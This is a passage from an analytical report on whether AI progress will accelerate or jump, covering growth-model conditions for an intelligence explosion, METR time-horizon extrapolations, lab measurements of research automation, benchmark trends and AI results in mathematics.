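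Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more tasks as AI improves. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power to do the work of another 100. Together, the people and the AI can do the work of 200 researchers at most, whether AI can do half of the tasks or nearly all of them. With the same computing power, the laboratory can add more automated researchers only if the AI becomes more efficient.

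The growth condition therefore becomes two conditions, and both must hold:

λη > β and λμ ÷ (1 − σ) > β.

Here a 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Dividing the left side of each condition by β gives a "return". An efficiency return of 1.5 means doubling the total research done so far brings one and a half doublings of efficiency. The capability return is the equivalent figure for the ceiling that human tasks impose. Progress accelerates if the lower of the two returns is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

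#### Tadepalli's estimates

Nobody can observe η or μ directly, so Tadepalli works with growth rates. He pools four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and finds that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

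Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He then counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that comes from better software, because he holds computing power fixed. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

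That figure is probably too high. It implies that better software alone would let AI take over almost 70% of the remaining human work every year. An AI also fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so a researcher has to check its work on them. But the true return could be a third of Tadepalli's estimate and still be above 1. This supports his most robust finding, that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

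Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency growth accounts for nearly half the uncertainty, and the estimates he pools for it range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

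AI progress needn't speed up sharply once it passes the threshold. In the long run, if no work is duplicated, each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by 2^(return − 1). With a return of 1.07, each doubling makes growth only about 5% faster, while a return of 2 makes it twice as fast. Under Tadepalli's central estimate, the loop would therefore sustain itself but look gradual for a long time.

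His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he accepts could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best people as merely more efficient, although some forecasters expect this ability to drive the explosion. The first omission tends to make the model's forecast too fast and the second too slow, and nobody knows which matters more.

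### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict in September 2026, a month before Tadepalli's paper. They multiply the strengths of three links in the loop, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. This is close to Tadepalli's 1.07, partly because the two papers share some data. For the effect of better algorithms, they use 6.5, meaning that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The remaining link must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

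Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

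An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI would be unlikely to increase that share so much unless the agents had become more useful.

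However, better algorithms might not help much without larger training runs, and researchers need computing power to test new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A thousand extra AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting to use the same machines.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling. Progress jumps and then returns to its old pace, but outsiders might mistake the jump for the start of an explosion.

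### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic has divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, and rates how much of each one AI does on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, but no part of the work was fully automated. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, gives the monthly figures from March to August as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%.

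Claude also helps produce the ratings. Globaia reports that these ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the scale leaves a lot of room for opinion, but Claude isn't an unusually bad judge. The share of tasks in the "leads" category can also climb faster than Claude improves. If Claude does slightly under half of many similar tasks, a small improvement could move them all into that category within a month or two.

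Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is about half that level, but it measures the share of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest without help, research would go about 35% faster. AI also helps with most of the other tasks, which adds to the gain, while checking its work reduces it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

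The amount of code is an even looser guide. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's post about this figure considered a team that spends half its time coding and half on other work, without which the code is useless. However fast coding becomes, that team can't usefully produce more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that other work limits Anthropic's engineers less than it limits this team, or that much of the extra code has little value.

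On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. This figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents that need this much help can still be very useful, but the time people have to supervise them limits how many the laboratory can use. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of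 the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam objected that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. If so, agents may be doing more work without getting better at the parts that hold research back. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar contrast in recent system cards, the documents laboratories publish about their models. The models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

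OpenAI's usage data suggest otherwise, since agents' success rates on tasks from its researchers generally rose between January and July. But the researchers chose the tasks, and presumably avoided ones they expected the agents to fail. Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt measures of activity, but it is weaker against a measured increase in how fast new models improve, which METR reported in November.

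### A faster pace at Anthropic

Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its own pace. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR made its own estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November.

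The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgement that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

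This is a change of pace rather than a jump, and it is the best evidence so far that the loop has a noticeable effect. AI contributed mostly by helping researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

There are several reasons for caution. Adding other laboratories' models to the earlier trend cuts the speed-up to 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has since caught up. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. And Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's word for the result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could help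 others go faster, which may well be true.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence. If the company moved only twice as fast, bottlenecks could explain the whole gap, but it seems more likely that they explain part of it and that the staff also exaggerated.

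Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill worked on both METR's report and the September paper. The report and the paper can be reconciled because Anthropic wasn't holding its other inputs fixed. A company that keeps adding staff and chips can double its pace with help from AI, even if the loop would die out without the added staff and chips. The staff polls don't settle the matter either, because by the September paper's arithmetic, doubling productivity meets the 15% threshold only if the newer model scores no more than about five points above the older one.

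### One step up or a loop?

The speed-up in METR's data may have been a one-time gain from useful coding agents, in which case Anthropic would continue at about twice its old pace. Or each gain may be speeding up the next, in which case the pace will keep rising. Globaia cites the publication *Scheme*, which points out that METR's report can't yet distinguish the two.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, entered METR's estimate into its own model on 10 November. If the pace holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If better AI speeds up AI research further, the model gives four to five years' worth. All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They mean an AI that can do all of a laboratory's coding and judge research ideas as well as its best people.

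A group of 22 researchers had warned in September that AI progress could become uncontrollably fast. In some of their paper's tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The *AI 2027* authors' earlier date relies heavily on about a year of data from one company, and they call their analysis highly preliminary. In August, even the most optimistic of them had given such a fast pace less than a 4% chance. Their surprise is a reason to take METR's result seriously, but also not to trust the new date much.

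METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Another year of measurements should help show whether the speed-up is a one-time gain or the loop. If the pace stayed near double the old one, that would favour a one-time gain. If it rose to three and then four times the old pace without faster growth in staff or chips, that would be strong evidence for the loop.

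### From AI research to running a company

AI only has to get better at AI research for the loop to work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, useful in the rest of the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. It takes longer to check whether an AI has chosen a good supplier or handled a lawsuit well.

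A fast loop could therefore produce an excellent innovator in AI research, and perhaps in mathematics, while AI managers kept improving at their old pace. Level 5 would then not arrive much sooner than without the loop.

But a narrow system might discover something that makes AI more broadly capable. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating a model's parameters while people use the model. This is close to the continual learning that many people think today's agents lack. If a narrow system found such an algorithm during an otherwise smooth acceleration, progress in AI research could remain gradual while AI's ability to run a company improved suddenly.

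## How far capability trends can be extended

To predict when AI will do the work of a company, people most often extend the trend in METR's chart of time horizons. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the trend is easy to continue. Far enough along, it reaches a year's work by 100 people, sometime between 2029 and 2033, but it is much harder to say what would happen then.

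### How METR fits a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written

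chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour one.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, so it doesn't have an even chance at each one. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

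| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

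The first four rows come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January, using a larger set of tasks. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, which changed the recent values somewhat. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR and warns against taking the figure literally.

Astra's figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The update adds much longer tasks, though most of their human completion times are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

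### Which doubling time?

In METR's January data, the doubling time is about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal reports a newer figure of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, from the November update.

The measured trend depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier task set, models' time horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

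Astra provides a small test of the competing growth rates, which METR published seven months before its release. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and Astra came out a little over nine months later. Doubling every 196 days would have given a horizon of about 14 hours by then, doubling every four months about 27, and doubling every 89 days about 48. The fastest rate came closest to Astra's horizon of a working week, if that means 40 hours. This is only one test, and the two models' horizons come from different sets of tasks, but it is a good reason not to rely on the slow average since 2019.

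Over a longer period the pace has been a bit slower. The increase from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 40 hours in September 2026 is 9.4 doublings, or one every four and a half months. Four months is therefore a reasonable middle value.

### From two days' work to 100 people's year

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. Sixteen hours is thus the last point that the old ruler could measure, and a natural place to start. The number of doublings needed is

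log₂(target length ÷ 16 hours),

and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Target | Human hours | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's working month | 167 | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| One person's working year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 people's working year | 200,000 | 13.6 | 3.3 years | 4.5 years | 7.3 years |

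Counting from May 2026, the milestone in the bottom row would be reached in 2029, 2030 or 2033. If the horizon is instead 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month after about seven months, a working year after about 20 months, and a year of work by 100 people after about 3.7 years, in the middle of 2030.

An error in the starting point matters less than the choice of doubling time. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months if each doubling takes four months. The choice of doubling time moves the last date by four years.

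The length of the extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the bottom row needs more doublings than METR has measured since GPT-4. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It has seen no sign of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it bends, so a good fit so far can't rule out a bend at, say, the eighth doubling. The slope may also change again, as it apparently did around 2024, and a few years of faster or slower doubling would make the bottom row badly wrong.

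### 100 people's year is not one long task

If the trend continues and METR reports a horizon of 200,000 hours in 2030, that would not necessarily mean AI could replace a firm of 100 people. METR doesn't count a task as long if people can easily split it into independent pieces. For example, METR treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

Much of a firm's work can be split this way. If 100 accountants each look after their own clients, their work for a year consists of 100 separate tasks of at most 2,000 hours each, and probably of many more tasks that are much shorter. Matching the firm would then take at most seven doublings, not 13.6, so the date in the bottom row is far too late for some organizations.

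For others it leaves out the hardest part. A hundred people who design an aircraft have to agree on a weight for the wings, notice when one team's change ruins another's plan, and settle arguments over money. None of the tasks in METR's original study involved other agents. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that coordinating or competing with other agents would probably make tasks harder. Few of the tasks required careful use of a limited resource, and few punished a mistake. Passing them is therefore better evidence that an AI has some of the abilities such work requires than that it has all of them. Still, an agent that can't debug a program for a day is unlikely to run a software company, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

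METR's human times may also overstate how long a task would take an insider. Its testers start each task with little background, like a new freelancer, while an employee who already knows the project might need a tenth of the time. A task that METR counts as 2,000 hours could then take that employee about five weeks. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

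Nobody has measured a horizon of even one working year. In the task set METR used in January, 31 of 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as a model released two months earlier, but it was difficult to say how much better it was because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical accident. METR's longer tasks have since eased this problem, but timing a person on a year-long task is very expensive, so estimates will probably replace measured times permanently.

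### Success on ordinary work

In a November post, OpenAI estimated how often its agents succeeded without help on its own researchers' tasks, which were not designed as a test. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks but still fail a fair number of short ones, so their success rate now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. These estimates are very rough because each curve is fitted to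 only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of task lengths in the data.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would put real work about 20 months behind the chart, a delay that seems too short to be reassuring. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, which would mean that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the chart suggests.

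OpenAI's figures support him at an 80% success rate but much less at 50%. The 80% figure matters more for level 5, because a company bears the consequences of its agents' mistakes. The 50% figure may be enough for level 4 where results are easy to check. The researchers also chose the tasks, and if they assign harder work as agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

An AI's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for running a business is a thousand times shorter than its horizon for debugging software, it is about ten doublings behind.

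METR's November update includes a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a test that experts want to use is a small piece of innovation, so this result is more relevant to level 4 than another week added to the time horizon would be. METR's scorers placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" the bar, while a year earlier they had placed every model "clearly below the bar". That looks like gradual improvement, but METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend.

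### What the Epoch index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is harder to picture than a measure in hours of human work, but it covers more kinds of test. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, about 1.07 years later. Epoch has published two estimates of the recent trend, 15 points a year from data up to December 2025 and 14 from data up to the start of September 2026.

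At 15 points a year, Epoch's index should have reached 166.1 by the time Astra came out. Astra scored 0.9 points above that. Dividing this surplus by the yearly rate, as AI Impacts does, gives a jump of 0.06 years, or three weeks. At 14 points a year, the expected score is 165.0 and the jump is seven weeks. Scores are rounded to whole points, and a point is worth about three and a half weeks, so the smaller surplus could be due entirely to rounding. The higher rate is also the fairer test, because Epoch estimated it before most of the period began. On this index, Brockman's "generational leap" arrived almost exactly when a straight-line forecast would have predicted. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2 and Google has released Gemini Neon, so this single comparison doesn't cover the whole autumn.

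The index did change pace earlier. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the best score rose about 90% faster afterward. This implies that the rate went from about 8 points a year to 15. A forecast that extended the old trend from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, a gap equal to more than two years of progress at the old rate. Astra, by comparison, was only weeks ahead of the new trend.

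The ECI and the time horizon also agree fairly well. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The agreement is reassuring about the measurements, but both rely mostly on tests with checkable answers, so they could mismeasure judgement in the same way.

Analysts agree less about the near-doubling of pace that METR found on Anthropic's version of the index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted quite well. So the data rule out a jump with no change of pace, but not a jump combined with a faster pace. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarizes, think faster growth in spending and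 other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the faster pace will last only as long as budgets keep growing.

### ARC-AGI-3, a candidate for a jump

One test did produce scores that look like a jump. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that measures how efficiently an AI system learns a new skill. The system gets no puzzle-specific instructions and has to work out the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra a "meaningful step change".

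Learning new skills is one of the abilities current AI may lack, so a jump here would be more interesting than a jump in spelling. Whether Astra's score was a jump depends on the curve used to extend the earlier scores. A straight line through the March and July scores gives about 40% for early September, which would put Astra three months ahead. But scores between 0 and 100% usually follow an S-shaped curve. If we assume one in which the logarithm of the odds of success rises steadily, the same two scores predict about 66%, which would put Astra slightly behind.

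Neither curve is very reliable, since two scores are barely a trend. The larger surprise was the rise from almost nothing to 30% in four months, but the test was too new for AI Impacts' method to convert that rise into years of progress. Broader and older metrics didn't rise as sharply. The ECI stayed close to its trend over the same months. Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average of many tests, which was the same as OpenAI's previous model. If a general ability to learn had arrived between March and September, at least one of these metrics would probably have risen abruptly. More likely, steadily improving models became good enough at this kind of puzzle within a few months of each other.

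The software around the model made a difference almost as large as several months of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, which the model achieved on the same day as the 62.7%. For the higher score, the "harness" (the program that feeds the puzzles to the model and manages its memory) used features designed by OpenAI. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, so it is the one to compare with other models' scores. The difference between March's 0.5% and September's 99.9% reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

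The foundation itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation's puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same action always has the same effect. An unpredictable supplier, who delivers late one month and on time the next, would be harder to handle.

### How the forecasters have done

Cotra made one of the few trend forecasts for 2026 that give a full range. In January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress had looked faster. In early March, after Opus 4.6, she wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of her range.

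*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a more mixed record. By August 2025, its forecast looked too fast. Forum users commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, was about 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of the month. The score had risen from about 64% at publication, roughly half the predicted gain. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and one commenter couldn't see how any model would reach the four hours that the scenario's curve showed for the end of the year.

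None did that year, but Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, a few months late, so the *AI 2027* scenario's curve was a decent guide to test results. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings on the speed of AI research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. The curve was a poor guide to ordinary work, where Naam finds the scenario more than 100 times too optimistic about the length of task AI can do. *AI 2027* had warned that real tasks might be harder than benchmark ones, and its authors have since revised their forecasts.

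Expert panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores. In 2026 the institute concluded that the median expert on its newer panel was probably still underestimating progress by a wide margin.

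Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the same event. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Yudkowsky won. If the figures were exactly 8% and 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had thought the two views equally credible should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of two-thirds. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano's view by only 92 to 84, or about 10%. The bet was sensible for Yudkowsky because he stood to gain much more credibility than he could lose.

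The gold medal is better evidence about how fast AI progressed than about whether it jumped. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard, one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. In 2025, AI systems reached gold by solving five of the six problems. They failed the hardest, which Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving by then. AI therefore reached silver before gold, much as he would have predicted, but years sooner than he expected.

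Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, who used to be on the slow side of these arguments, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. That date is extreme even among people who worry about such things, but it shows that gradual arrival offers little comfort if progress is fast. Forecasters who had seen the same chart in the METR report also disagreed about timing. Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that an AI able to automate AI research fully was less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, while the *AI 2027* team thought it more likely than not.

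Forecasts based on long-run averages, and those made by cautious experts, have been too low for AI's test scores, while extrapolations from test scores have overestimated what AI can do at work. The dates in the extrapolation table are probably about right over the next year or two for the kind of task METR tests, and probably too early for the work of most organizations.

### What a fair test needs

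The debate over jumps would progress faster if people defined a jump in advance. Sarma and colleagues found that the field has few forecasts old enough to check, and that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years. They recommend frequent measurements that can detect a break in a trend as well as extend it.

The metric has to specify details that people usually leave for later, such as the harness, the success rate and the time limit. Someone who could choose the harness after seeing the scores could have drawn almost any conclusion from ARC-AGI-3. It also helps to name a broader metric that should change if the jump is real.

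Forecasters should choose the trend curve and its error band at the same time. Suppose they agree at the end of 2026 that the 80% horizon on a set of office tasks is 16 minutes and doubles every five months. They would then expect a horizon of about 84 minutes a year later, or about 7.4 hours if a jump added an extra year's progress. If they allow a factor of two either way, anything from 42 minutes to 2.8 hours is on trend, and 7.4 hours is well above it. But if the error band were as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, whose upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate, even 7.4 hours would count as on trend. Much of the past argument about jumps in time horizons has been about differences that METR could not have measured.

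Testing should happen on fixed dates and include unreleased models, but outsiders can't count on getting access to them. Mother Jones notes that METR's access depends on company policy, although Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff members access much like an employee's. After a surprising score, it takes several more scores to tell a jump from a change in the rate of progress.

The choice of tasks matters most. For level 4, the AI should have to pose questions as well as answer them, and experts should decide which proposals they would spend their own time on without knowing which came from AI. For level 5, the tasks should include other agents with their own aims, a limited budget and mistakes that cost money, all of which METR's tasks mostly lack. Since yes-or-no scores give little early warning, the scorers should also record how close each attempt came to succeeding, as METR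 did with its bar for useful evaluations.

A failed experiment would be evidence only about the model tested and the date of the test. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend repeating failed experiments as new models arrive and comparing the results with what agents could do six months or a year earlier. Two or three such repeats on a realistic business or research task would be better evidence about levels 4 and 5 than another ten doublings on a chart of software tasks.

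## Whether innovation by AI came gradually

AI has made its clearest discoveries in mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof. In 2025, AI systems were slightly improving known methods and solving minor open problems. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. AI went through many intermediate stages, as the gradual view predicts, but some of its results were far ahead of what earlier results suggested.

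### From better programs to new theorems

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write many versions of a program, scores each one, and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 takes 49. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so AlphaEvolve could help only where they already knew how to measure how good an answer was.

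Laboratories also tried to solve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left over a thousand of them, some easy and some very hard. The first attempts were unimpressive. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten, but the model had only found solutions that were already published. The following month, a system from the company Harmonic proved a version of another problem that was probably easier than the one Erdős meant. In January 2026 OpenAI and Harmonic claimed to have solved one more. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work and doubted that the approach was new.

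By May 2026 AI was both assisting mathematicians and making discoveries itself. Google presented an "AI co-mathematician", designed to work on research problems alongside a person. The same month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Supercar Blondie's *There's a math mystery that's been unsolved for 80 years* quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who thought the result showed that models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". In July somebody submitted a formal version of the disproof, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, said the formal proof ran to 1.2 million lines and that people helped produce it.

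The next result came from an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that controls how prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all the "nontrivial" zeros lie on a single line. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis, but in August Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line. The previous record, from 2020, was about 42%.

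Claude generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument and checked it for gaps before it was formalized in Lean. Someone later reached the same figures by a different method, which makes a mistake very unlikely.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

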